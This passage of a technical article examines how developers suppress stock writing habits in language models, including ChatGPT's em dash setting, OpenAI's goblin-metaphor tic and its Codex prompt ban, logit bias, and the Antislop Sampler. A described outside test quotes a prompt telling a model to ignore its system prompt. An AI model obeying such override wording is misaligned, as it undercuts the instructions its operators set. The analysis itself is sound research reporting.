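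The example is relevant to em dashes because the model has to follow the rule across several replies. However, the user states the rule in the chat rather than in custom instructions, and each reply is only a few words long, so the model has few chances to break it. thezvi thought the result would be nice if it was consistent, but presumed that OpenAI had cherry-picked its examples.

OpenAI's more technical documents add little. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a safety report that accompanied the release, mentions only "improved instruction following". Its tests cover matters such as disallowed content, attempts to get around safety rules, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and none measures how well the models follow instructions about style.

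OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) tells developers that the model is "excellent at instruction-following" and easier to steer in personality, tone and formatting. It recommends writing clear instructions and checking them for conflicts. One of its sample prompts, for a customer support agent, contains three em dashes, including one in the phrase "You're not cold—you're simply economy-minded". A developer who added an em dash ban to that prompt would also be giving the model three examples that violate the ban.

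Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, came closest to disclosing what changed about custom instructions in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. She wrote that the company had "improved how custom instructions work" for users who wanted finer control. That could refer to the model, to the text around the instructions, or to the change that made new settings apply to ongoing chats.

Gizmodo guessed that OpenAI had found a way to "weight custom instructions more heavily". This describes the result more than the method, since language models have no standard setting for the weight of an instruction. OpenAI could have produced the same effect in several ways:

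- It could have trained the model on more examples in which a good answer must follow a saved preference. This should improve obedience to many kinds of instruction.
- It could have rewritten the text that introduces custom instructions. This should help with all custom instructions but not with requests made in the chat.
- It could have trained specifically on requests to avoid em dashes, which might leave other habits as hard to suppress as before.

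Adaptive reasoning may also have contributed. GPT-5.1 Instant can reason before it answers, and Candussio and colleagues found that another OpenAI model avoided forbidden words more often when it could reason first. But OpenAI says this reasoning is for challenging questions, so it may not start when someone asks for a short email.

The first explanation is the most likely, because OpenAI claimed a general improvement in instruction following and some early users reported one. thezvi quotes a user who said GPT-5.1 followed a custom instruction not to act like an echo chamber, which earlier versions had not followed. thezvi's own experience was similar. Freeburg later found that GPT-5.4 obeyed an explicit em dash ban much better than GPT-4.1. This also fits a general improvement, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came with GPT-5.1.

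### What users reported after the fix

Some users immediately said the fix had not worked. Gizmodo found replies to Altman's post showing that ChatGPT still produced em dashes despite the instruction. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025) quotes another reply: "Told it to stop using em dashes… it replied with an em dash".

These replies show that the instruction did not work for everyone, but not how often it failed. Altman's post had more than 274,000 views when Storyboard18 wrote about it. Even if the instruction now worked for 99 percent of users, an audience that large could include more than 2,000 people for whom it failed, and they had more reason to reply than people who noticed nothing wrong.

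Some of the complaints may not concern GPT-5.1. OpenAI was releasing the model gradually, first to paying users and then to free users. For the first week, enterprise and education customers had GPT-5.1 only if they switched it on, and paying subscribers could still choose GPT-5 for three months. A user who tried the instruction on the day of Altman's post could easily have been testing the old model. The person who complained of "peak betrayal" did not say which model had answered or whether the request was in custom instructions. Digital Trends warns that a request made in the chat may not work, but gives no source.

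Another early user thought that GPT-5.1 used fewer em dashes but many more colons instead. It is unclear from the comment, which thezvi quotes, whether this happened with a custom instruction or by default. A second user suspected that OpenAI had replaced one set of stock patterns with another that was harder to notice, but admitted having no proof.

There is no known systematic before-and-after test of the fix. While ChatGPT offered both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, a paying subscriber could easily have given them the same few hundred writing tasks, with and without the custom instruction, and counted the em dashes in each set. If GPT-5.1 had produced 300 replies in a row without an em dash when given the instruction, its failure rate would very probably have been below 1 percent, since a model with a 1 percent failure rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of such a run. The replies without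 the instruction would have shown whether the default had also changed. As it stands, Altman's claim is supported by his word, OpenAI's, and scattered reports from users.

### Whether the fix shows control or a lack of it

Digital Trends welcomed the change for giving users more control. Many users worried that em dashes made their writing look machine-made, and a saved preference spares them from editing the dashes out of every draft. Making the ban optional also makes sense because people disagree about em dashes. In one reply in Storyboard18, a user who likes them hoped to use them again without being accused of relying on AI.

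Gizmodo drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if each user has to ask for fewer em dashes, OpenAI probably does not understand why the model overuses them and cannot yet solve the problem for everyone. Gizmodo's headline makes fun of the contrast between success with a punctuation mark and OpenAI's long-term goal of artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most kinds of work.

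The optional fix is weak evidence that OpenAI could not change the default, because the company may have had good reasons to leave it alone. According to Altman, for example, some users like em dashes. But he had also called for a fix in July 2025, and four months later OpenAI offered only a way to opt out. This gives Gizmodo's reading some support, though it is unclear whether OpenAI had tried and failed to lower the default or had put other work first. Some later models use fewer em dashes by default, so the problem was not permanent.

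Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raised a different doubt in a reply that thezvi quotes. He asked whether OpenAI had solved the underlying problems with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on raters' preferences) or had only removed the most useful sign that a text came from a chatbot. thezvi had a similar worry, since em dashes make AI output so easy to spot, but added that a fully general ability to follow stated preferences would be encouraging.

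Testing whether custom instructions against "delve" or "it's not X, it's Y" work better in GPT-5.1 than in GPT-5 could answer part of Gwern's question. If OpenAI improved instruction following in general, they should work better in GPT-5.1. If it trained only against the em dash, they should work about as badly as before. Neither result would show that OpenAI had corrected the cause of these habits, because a model can learn to obey a ban while its training still makes the banned pattern more likely in every conversation without one.

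## OpenAI's goblin metaphors: a system-prompt ban and a repair in training

OpenAI has traced at least one writing habit to a specific cause in its own training. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains how the company found the cause, banned the creatures in one product's system prompt, and changed its training so that later models would not pick up the habit.

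### How OpenAI found the cause

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI was not especially alarmed. Such increases can sound larger than they are. For example, if one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 would have done so afterwards.

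Goblin mentions rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time they were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. In the system prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response from the other personalities.

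The prompt could explain part of this, since it asked for playful language. People who choose a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games. But mentions had been growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that its training was amplifying the habit.

OpenAI looked at reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's practice answers. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

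OpenAI does not say how many datasets it checked, but the smallest number that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with higher scores in 16. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward and the 21 datasets were independent, a share at least that high would occur about 1.3 percent of the time. The reward therefore probably did favor creatures, though OpenAI does not report by how much.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the topic as an explanation, but the reward may still not have favoured the word itself, because answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing each goblin with a plainer comparison and scoring the answer again. The effect on the model is similar either way, because training makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that contributed nothing to the score.

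### How the habit spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit spread beyond that prompt, it tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

The softmax function shows how this can happen. The model uses the same weights with and without the Nerdy prompt. Suppose that training raises the logit of "goblin" by $\delta$ in both conditions. If the word's old probability at some point in a text was $p$, its new probability is

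$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}} \approx p\,e^{\delta}$$

The approximation holds as long as the word remains rare. With $\delta = 2.3$, the probability rises about tenfold with or without the Nerdy prompt. It might go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 without it. Goblins would still be far more common under the Nerdy prompt. We would expect OpenAI's result if the model had learned to write "goblin" more readily in general and had hardly learned to reserve it for the Nerdy prompt. A reward that applies under one prompt doesn't discourage the word under the others.

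The released models show a less even pattern. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's charts for the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | fell | below 1 |

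If training had raised the logit equally everywhere, these multiples would be roughly the same. OpenAI does not explain the difference. Its training measurements may cover only part of the process that produced GPT-5.4, and each personality has its own instructions and users. The order of the personalities suggests that the habit spread most to those with a similarly playful tone and did not spread to the businesslike ones. Most ChatGPT users would have noticed a much smaller change than Nerdy users did.

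A habit can also spread when a company reuses a model's answers as training material. OpenAI describes a feedback loop, which works like this:

1. A reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of those answers happen to contain a goblin.
3. The model starts to mention goblins more often in its practice answers.
4. Some practice answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the answers it is given.
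5. The model becomes more likely to write about goblins, and so do any later models that learn from its answers.

Supervised fine-tuning can pass the habit to a model that was not trained with the Nerdy reward, because it raises the probability of each word in an example, regardless of why the word is there. OpenAI adds that preference data can spread a tic in the same way. For instance, if both answers in a pair come from a model with the habit, the preferred one may well contain a goblin metaphor.

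OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. This is strong evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI did not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the reused answers, so the comparison does not show how much of the increase came from them.

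### The ban in the Codex prompt

OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblin metaphors, so it could not prevent the habit from the start. Employees noticed the metaphors as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction against them to the Codex prompt, a change that required no further training.

The instruction bars the model from talking about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. It became public when OpenAI posted the code for the command-line version of Codex. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026) quotes a report by Ars Technica, which found the line twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions for GPT-5.5. Instructions for earlier models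 in the same file did not include it.

The six named creatures are the ones OpenAI identified as tics, and frogs are not on the list. The words "other animals or creatures" should stop the model from switching to imps or badgers. The exception for relevant creatures lets a programmer discuss the trolls in a fantasy game, but the model has to judge what is relevant each time.

In the same prompt, OpenAI also tells GPT-5.5 not to use emojis or em dashes "unless explicitly instructed". Codex users who want em dashes therefore have to request them, whereas ChatGPT users have to ask for fewer. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes another line, which forbids platitudes of the form "I will do X, not Y" and a similar form with "rather than". These closely resemble "it's not X, it's Y" and the "rather than" clauses that reward models have been found to favour.

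A ban on goblins should be easier to follow than a ban on em dashes, because even a long answer has few places where a goblin would fit. The main risk is the pink elephant problem, in which telling a model not to mention something can make it more likely to do so. Each copy of the line names six creatures in the prompt of a model that already mentions them too often.

### Whether the ban worked

OpenAI did not publish figures on how often goblins appeared in the model's output with and without the ban. Anyone could run a controlled test, though, using a command OpenAI published for users who wanted the goblins back. The command copies the GPT-5.5 instructions, deletes every line containing the word "goblins", and starts Codex with what remains. This removes both copies of the ban and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

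The available evidence shows that GPT-5.5 had the habit without the ban. Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models, published a plot of creature words in the answers of successive GPT models. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that Arena confirmed the increase in these words for GPT-5.5 and said it had no instruction of its own against gremlins. But Arena's users were not working in Codex, and Arena had no results with the ban to compare.

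Users of OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a person's computer, had also noticed the goblins. According to Gizmodo, Google employee Barron Roth searched chat logs and found that one of his agents running on GPT-5.5 had used "goblin" in several messages in one day, apparently to mean something like "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the ban.

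Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, similarly inferred from the ban that the model would probably mention goblins a lot without it. In a post that Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces, he reasoned that companies keep system prompts as short as possible. His conclusion is plausible, but this prompt is 3,500 words long and repeats itself, so it is not as short as possible.

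*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an outside test posted on the forum LessWrong, compared five models' answers with and without the Codex prompt. It asked for a creature starting with G and for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". Each model answered each question ten times with the prompt and ten times without it. The table shows how many answers in each set of ten were "goblin".

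| Model | Creature, no system prompt | Creature, Codex prompt | Favourite word, no system prompt | Favourite word, Codex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 never answered "goblin", so the test cannot show whether the ban suppressed the word in the model it was written for. In GPT-5.2, the total fell from 13 of 20 answers to one. The ban or any other instruction in the Codex prompt may have caused the drop.

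With the Codex prompt, GPT-5.4 stopped mentioning goblins in response to one question but started mentioning them in response to the other, which was about creatures. The question about creatures also told the model to ignore its system prompt and added "you know what to write". Since the system prompt banned goblins, this wording could reasonably be read as a hint to mention them, so the result may not be an example of the pink elephant problem.

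The post also reports asking the models what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.5 mentioned no goblins in ten replies with the Codex prompt or in ten without it. The post treats the scarcity of goblins as evidence against the theory that training on human feedback caused the habit, and leans towards the idea that coding personas sometimes bring it out.

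OpenAI's findings are better evidence about the cause, because it could examine its own rewards and training data. The outside test was also badly suited to finding the habit, because OpenAI had reported goblins appearing in metaphors, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. Even for the longer replies, finding no goblins in ten is compatible with a true rate of about one in four. The idea about personas may still be partly right. OpenAI joked that Codex is "quite nerdy", and the line just before the first copy of the ban instructs the model to match its tone to its personality.

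### Style bans in Anthropic's published prompts

The Codex prompt became public along with the program's code, whereas Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude chat apps as a matter of policy. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and prompt updates do not apply to developers who use Claude through the API.

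Some of the published lines concern style. One prompt in Anthropic's *System prompts* tells Claude not to use lists in casual or emotional conversations unless the user asks for one. Any bullet points it does use should normally be at least one or two sentences long. The limit on lists depends on the kind of conversation, much as the goblin ban depends on relevance.

A closer parallel appeared in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts Anthropic published for the two models. In the Opus 4.6 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". It also told Claude not to use emotes or actions between asterisks, such as a smile or shrug, unless the user asked for them. Both instructions were gone from the Opus 4.7 prompt ten weeks later.

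Willison presumes that Anthropic dropped the lines because the new model no longer had the habits. If so, they were a stopgap until a better-trained model arrived, like the goblin ban. But Anthropic may instead have found that the lines did little, or may have wanted a shorter prompt. Willison's explanation could be tested by running both models without a system prompt and counting how often each uses the three words.

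### The repair in training

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after releasing GPT-5.4. In training, it removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words.

Only the retirement of the Nerdy personality has had a visible result. Mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, dropped afterwards, and OpenAI attributes the drop to the missing personality. If Nerdy produced 66.7 percent of mentions, as the earlier shares indicate, and its users moved to other personalities and saw goblins at the average rate there, total mentions would fall by about 66 percent. But retiring a personality removes a system prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the drop doesn't show whether the changes to training worked.

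Removing the reward stops training from strengthening the habit in the same way again, but it leaves the goblin metaphors in answers that earlier models already produced. If those answers went into the next model's fine-tuning data, the new model could learn the habit from them even without the old reward, so the data needed filtering too.

A crude word filter would remove answers that mention creatures for good reason, such as a fairy tale about a troll or advice on keeping pigeons off a balcony. OpenAI evidently looked at how the words were used, since it judged most uses of "frog" acceptable, but it does not say how much legitimate material it removed. A filter also catches only the words that someone has thought to look for. The Nerdy reward may have encouraged other playful mannerisms that are harder to search for than "goblin". OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing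 model behaviour, which could help find them.

PC Gamer called the instruction in Codex a "band aid solution" that did not address the root cause. That fairly describes the ban, and GPT-5.5 did need it. But OpenAI had also changed the training reward and data, so the criticism does not apply to its whole response.

Only models that OpenAI trained entirely after those changes can show whether the repair worked, and no goblin counts for such models are known. A useful count would need to come from conversations without a creature ban in the prompt, because a ban could hide a habit that remained after the new training.

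## Blocking phrases while the model writes

A ban in the prompt still leaves the model to choose every word. Software that acts at the sampling step gives developers more control because it can block individual tokens or phrases. Developers can also turn it on or off for each request.

### Banning single tokens

The simplest method is a setting called logit bias. A developer lists some tokens and gives each a number from −100 to 100, and the software adds that number to the token's logit at every step. Adding $b$ to the logit of a token with probability $p$ multiplies its odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^b$. At $b = -100$, that factor is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, so in practice the software never picks the token.

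Developers usually want to ban words, but the setting works on tokens, and one word can have several. OpenAI explains that "time" has one token by itself and another with a space in front, so a developer has to ban both. With both banned, GPT-3.5 continued "Once upon a" with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from the first line of Poe's "The Raven".

Banning every obvious token may still fail to block a phrase. In *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words when logit_bias is set*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user banned the two tokens that make up "Hello World" and prompted the model to output the phrase. The model produced "hello, world!", which uses four other tokens. The user banned those too, and the model still produced "Hello World".

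Longer words cause the opposite problem, because a ban can block too much. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" followed by "atonic". To stop the word before it starts, a developer has to ban "cat", which also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Banning "atonic" instead would let the model write "cat" and then force it to finish the word some other way. The problem is worse for phrases, since banning the first token of "voice barely above a whisper" could stop the model from writing the ordinary word "voice" at all.

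*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* describes an early use of the setting in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that let players ban words from their stories. In one example, penalizing the tokens for "Paris" changed the content of GPT-3's answer as well as its wording. When asked about the capital of France, the model answered "France is a country".

### Why one dash needs many bans

The em dash should suit this method better, since it is a single character that a writer can nearly always replace. But models often have separate tokens for common sequences of characters, and em dashes frequently stand next to the same few words. sam-paech, in *squash the em-dash*, a script last updated in October 2025, listed 54 tokens to ban in an OpenAI model called chatgpt-4o-latest. (The account belongs to Samuel Paech, the lead author of *Antislop*.)

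Forty of the 54 tokens contain an em dash. In 23 of these, a word follows the dash, as in "—and", "—which" and "—including". Most of the others combine it with spaces, line breaks, punctuation or more dashes. If a developer banned only the plain dash, the model could still write "—and" as a single token.

The remaining 14 tokens contain en dashes or horizontal bars, similar marks that could replace the em dash. Blocking en dashes also stops the model from using them in ranges such as 1914–18, where they are standard. The list doesn't include hyphens, so the model could still write a double hyphen.

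The script prompts the model for a sentence that would normally include an em dash and prints the reply, but sam-paech reports no results. The list also works only for models that divide text into tokens the same way. A developer using another company's model would have to compile a new list.

### What a weaker penalty does

A developer can also choose a milder penalty than −100, so that a banned word is unlikely but still possible. Vincent Schmalbach's *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words* describes a small test of this in the summer of 2026. Schmalbach had DeepSeek V4 Flash edit eight AI-generated articles twice each without changing their facts, once with no bias and once with a bias of −8 on blacklisted tokens.

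The eight originals contained 264 blacklisted words, and the versions edited with the bias contained 180, a reduction of 32 percent. Schmalbach does not give the count for the versions edited without the bias, but those shared about 98 percent of their five-word sequences with the originals, so ordinary editing probably removed few of the words.

Two-thirds of the words survived even though a bias of −8 divides a token's odds by nearly 3,000. At that bias, a token keeps at least an even chance only if its original probability was above about 99.97 percent. That would be rare in most writing, but this model was copying most of each article word for word, and the next word is often almost certain when a model copies. Some words may also have survived because the blacklist missed one of their tokens.

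With a penalty of −100, every word on the blacklist disappeared, but the model repeated the same text until it reached the length limit. In separate tests, strengthening the penalty from −4 to −12 did not consistently remove more words.

Even at −8, the bias introduced errors. In one article, "That detail matters because" became the ungrammatical "That details why". The bias also removed "appears" from a cautious claim, making it a flat assertion. Schmalbach accepted seven of the eight edits made without the bias and six of the eight made with it. A difference of one article could easily be chance, but these errors are what one would expect from a method that lowers a word's score without checking whether the sentence needs it.

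Vincent Schmalbach also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a written list of 93 words to avoid. Across five articles, the list cut uses of those words from 11 to one, but two of the articles lost or changed information. A written ban can therefore damage the content too. The two tests used different models and articles, so they do not show which method is better.

### How the Antislop Sampler works

Paech and colleagues built the Antislop Sampler to act only after the model has written a complete banned pattern. It works as follows:

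1. The model writes as usual, and the sampler records each token together with the probabilities at that step.
2. After each token, or after a short chunk of tokens, the sampler searches the text for anything on the banlist.
3. If it finds a banned pattern, it goes back to the pattern's first token and discards the text from there on.
4. It multiplies that token's probability at that position by $10^{-10s}$. The ban strength $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses.
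5. It picks a token from the adjusted probabilities, and the model continues from there.

If "catatonic" is on the banlist, the model can still write "cat". The sampler intervenes only when "atonic" follows, and it lowers the probability of "cat" only at that position.

Multiplying a token's probability by $10^{-10s}$ has the same effect as subtracting about $23s$ from its logit. Schmalbach's bias of −8 therefore corresponds to a ban strength of about 0.35. The sampler can subtract at most about 23, compared with 100 for logit bias, and it applies its penalties in far fewer places.

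Sometimes the sampler picks the same token again despite its lower probability. It then accepts the token and ignores the pattern at that position to avoid an endless loop. Paech and colleagues call this soft banning, because a banned word can still appear when the model has no good alternative. At $s = 1$, the token's probability falls by a factor of ten billion, effectively a complete ban.

ExLlama, a program for running language models, already used similar backtracking to ban strings outright. Other samplers deal with repetition but cannot target a particular habit. DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") prevents a model from repeating sequences that are already in the current text, so it would not block a phrase that appears once in every story. XTC ("Exclude Top Choices") removes the most probable tokens, whether or not the model overuses them.

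### How min-p decides whether a banned word survives

When the sampler picks a replacement, it uses a filter called min-p to exclude tokens that make no sense. According to the documentation of llm-samplers, a software library, the filter multiplies the probability of the most likely token by a fixed number and discards every token whose probability is below the result. If that number is 0.1 and the most likely token has a probability of 50 percent, only tokens with at least 5 percent remain. If the most likely token has a probability of 2 percent, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent.

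Paech and colleagues illustrate soft banning with a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the banlist. The ban strength is 0.2 and min-p is 0.1. The model begins "The art of" and continues with "Tapestry", which had a probability of 0.99 at that point. The next most likely token was "Mural", at 0.0005. The sampler goes back and reduces the probability of "Tapestry":

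$$0.99 \times 10^{-10 \times 0.2} = 0.0099$$

"Tapestry" is now 100 times less likely than before, but it is still the most likely token. The sampler discards any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, or 0.00099, and "Mural" has only about half of that. "Tapestry" is the only token left, so the sampler picks it again and keeps it.

Before the reduction, all the tokens other than "Tapestry" and "Mural" had a combined probability of 0.0095. Without min-p, they would have nearly half of the total afterward, so the essay might well continue with a word that makes no sense.

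The outcome depends heavily on the ban strength. The table extends the example to other values of $s$, assuming for simplicity that "Tapestry" and "Mural" are the only candidates.

| Ban strength | Reduced probability of "Tapestry" | Word the sampler picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | always "Tapestry" |
| 0.3 | 0.00099 | "Tapestry" 66%, "Mural" 34% |
| 0.4 | 0.000099 | "Tapestry" 17%, "Mural" 83% |
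| 0.5 | 0.0000099 | always "Mural" |

At a strength of 0.5, the model would begin an essay on tapestry weaving by praising the art of the "mural" instead of the "tapestry". The switch happens between about 0.23 and 0.43, and the exact range depends on how likely the alternatives are, so a developer has to find a suitable strength by experiment.

### How well it worked on fiction

The main test used gemma-3-12b and banlists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. The published settings for the shortest list ban 1,000 single words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases, all of which the model overused in fiction. For each condition, Paech and colleagues generated 1,000 pieces of creative writing from Reddit prompts that they had not used to compile the lists.

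At full strength, the sampler suppressed 100 percent of the banned patterns, and the writing scored slightly higher for quality than the untreated model's 67.8 out of 100. With token banning at −100 and 8,000 patterns, the quality score fell to 28, and the output was repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. A second test with 96 prompts from another collection gave similar results.

The 100 percent figure mainly confirms that the program works, since a program that rejects every banned pattern it finds will leave none behind. Complete suppression can also require a setting that, when no acceptable replacement passes the filters, relaxes them one at a time until an allowed token gets through. This setting is off in the configuration that Paech and colleagues published for producing training data, so some banned patterns may remain.

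The quality scores are more informative, but they have limits. GPT-5 rated each story separately on spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. This can reasonably detect broken text, but it is a poor measure of whether the sampler improved the writing, because it misses habits that are only noticeable across several stories. Someone who reads ten stories will notice if the heroine is always called Elara, but a judge that sees only one has no reason to object to the name.

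Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the quality tests. The abstract of the version they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, repeats the main claims from October 2025. Thoughtworks' *Anti-slopping*, a June 2026 article on the same research, gives the same figures and still relies on GPT-5's scores.

Blocking the first token of 8,000 patterns removes a large part of a model's ordinary vocabulary, and few developers would try it. Token banning's poor score of 28 shows that the method doesn't work for long lists of words and phrases, but we can infer little from it about short lists like sam-paech's 54 dash tokens.

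The results may also not carry over from fiction to factual writing. A story can usually do without "shimmered" or "flickered", but a technical report may need one exact term. In Schmalbach's test, which is closer to that situation, the bias changed the meaning of one article in eight. Nobody has reported a similar test of the Antislop Sampler on factual articles, where its more selective penalties might do less harm.

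### When the user asks for a banned phrase

Banning a phrase can get in the way when a user wants to use it. To test this, Paech and colleagues asked for a 500-word story that used a banned phrase exactly three times. A good method should suppress the phrase in ordinary stories but allow it when the user asks for it.

A ban strength of 0.4 gave the best balance between suppressing banned patterns and allowing them on request. At this setting, the sampler removed about 90 percent of the patterns from ordinary stories but did not suppress them at all when the prompt demanded them.

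The prompt included the phrase and instructions on how often to use it, which would make the phrase very likely wherever it fit. Real requests are often less direct. Someone who asks for an essay on medieval wall hangings needs the word "tapestry" but may never mention it, so the word could be less probable and the ban more likely to block it.

### Rules for "not X, but Y"

The construction "it's not X, it's Y" has no fixed wording, so a list of phrases cannot cover it. For such cases, Paech and colleagues used regular expressions, which are search patterns that can match text of varying content and length. One of their five rules looks for a word such as "isn't" or "not", followed by up to 120 characters, a punctuation mark, and then "it", "they", "you" or "that" with a form of "to be".

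When a rule matches, the sampler goes back to the start of the match and picks a different token. In a test on qwen3-4b, a small open model that overused the construction, the rules reduced its frequency to zero. As with the banlists, the design guarantees this for any sentence that matches a rule. The rules do not cover other ways of making the same contrast, such as "less a plan than a wish".

The rules can also catch sentences that aren't clichés. For example, "The door wasn't locked; it was jammed" fits the pattern described above, although it only explains why the door would not open. Paech and colleagues wrote dozens of exceptions into the rules to reduce such errors, including one that exempts "not" when a unit of time such as "minutes" or "hours" follows.

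Every match begins with a negative word, so when the sampler goes back to the start of a match, it discourages the model from using that word where it had just chosen it. The model can safely take the sentence in another direction in a story, but in an incident report, a sentence that began as "The cause was not a software fault" could end up blaming the software. Paech and colleagues reported how often the construction appeared but gave no quality scores for this test.

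### What blocking costs

Every time the sampler goes back, the model has to rewrite part of the text. If a 1,000-token story triggers 100 corrections and each discards 20 tokens, the model generates 3,000 tokens to deliver 1,000. Its throughput, the amount of finished text it produces per second, therefore falls by 67 percent.

Paech and colleagues found that, on a single Nvidia H100 processor, blocking 1,000 patterns cut throughput by 69 percent and blocking 8,000 cut it by 96 percent. To serve the same number of users, a company would need about three times as many processors for the shorter list and 25 times as many for the longer one.

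Paech and colleagues describe these as worst-case figures and consider such long lists excessive for most purposes. Part of the slowdown comes from their software, which generates text in chunks and checks each chunk only when it is complete. They expect the sampler to run faster if it is built into vLLM, the program that ran the model.

Banning only em dashes should require little extra computation. If the sampler checked every token, it would discard one token for each dash, or about ten per 1,000 words for a model like GPT-4.1. One banlist entry would also cover all 40 em dash tokens on sam-paech's list, because the sampler searches the finished text and would find the dash even in "—and". Paech and colleagues did not report testing this.

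Backtracking also causes a problem for chatbots that display each word as the model produces it. The sampler may not reject a sentence until the model has written more than 100 characters past the start of a match, so the chatbot must either hold back text until the sampler has checked it or delete words the user has already read.

The larger obstacle for most people is access. The Antislop Sampler needs direct control of the model, or an API that returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens and lets the software resume writing from any point in the text. Logit bias requires less access, but many companies do not offer it. Vincent Schmalbach tried the setting on nine OpenAI models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, and all of them rejected it. Anthropic's API has no such setting.

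OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, listed 115 models that supported logit bias on 29 July 2026. But one provider of a Qwen model rejected every request that used it, and one provider of a GPT-OSS model accepted a ban of −100 but ignored it. So before relying on the setting, a developer should ban a common word and check that it disappears.

People who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' apps can't do any of this. Developers who can run a model themselves look for a more permanent method mainly because blocking phrases slows the model down. Paech and colleagues reuse the sampler's corrections as training data for FTPO, which changes the model's weights so that it avoids the patterns at its normal speed.

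## Training phrases out of the model

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains a model to avoid unwanted phrases, so they don't have to be suppressed each time it generates text. Only someone with access to the model's weights can use it, and each new model needs its own round of training.

### Why the change has to be large

FTPO targets the tokens a model scores highest. Paech explains in *Auto-Antislop*, the guide to the project's software, that the unwanted token appears so often because it is usually the most probable one by a wide margin.

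Suppose that after "Once upon a time, Princess", a model gives "Elara" a probability of 90 percent and "Nadia" 2 percent. The logit of "Elara" is higher than that of "Nadia" by ln(90/2), or about 3.8. To put "Nadia" ahead by 2 instead, training has to shift the gap by 5.8, which changes the odds between the two names by a factor of more than 300.

Training makes that change by altering weights that the model uses for everything it writes, so other logits move too, in stories without a princess and in answers to maths problems. If they move far enough, the model starts to repeat itself, misspell words or write nonsense.

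### What a training example contains

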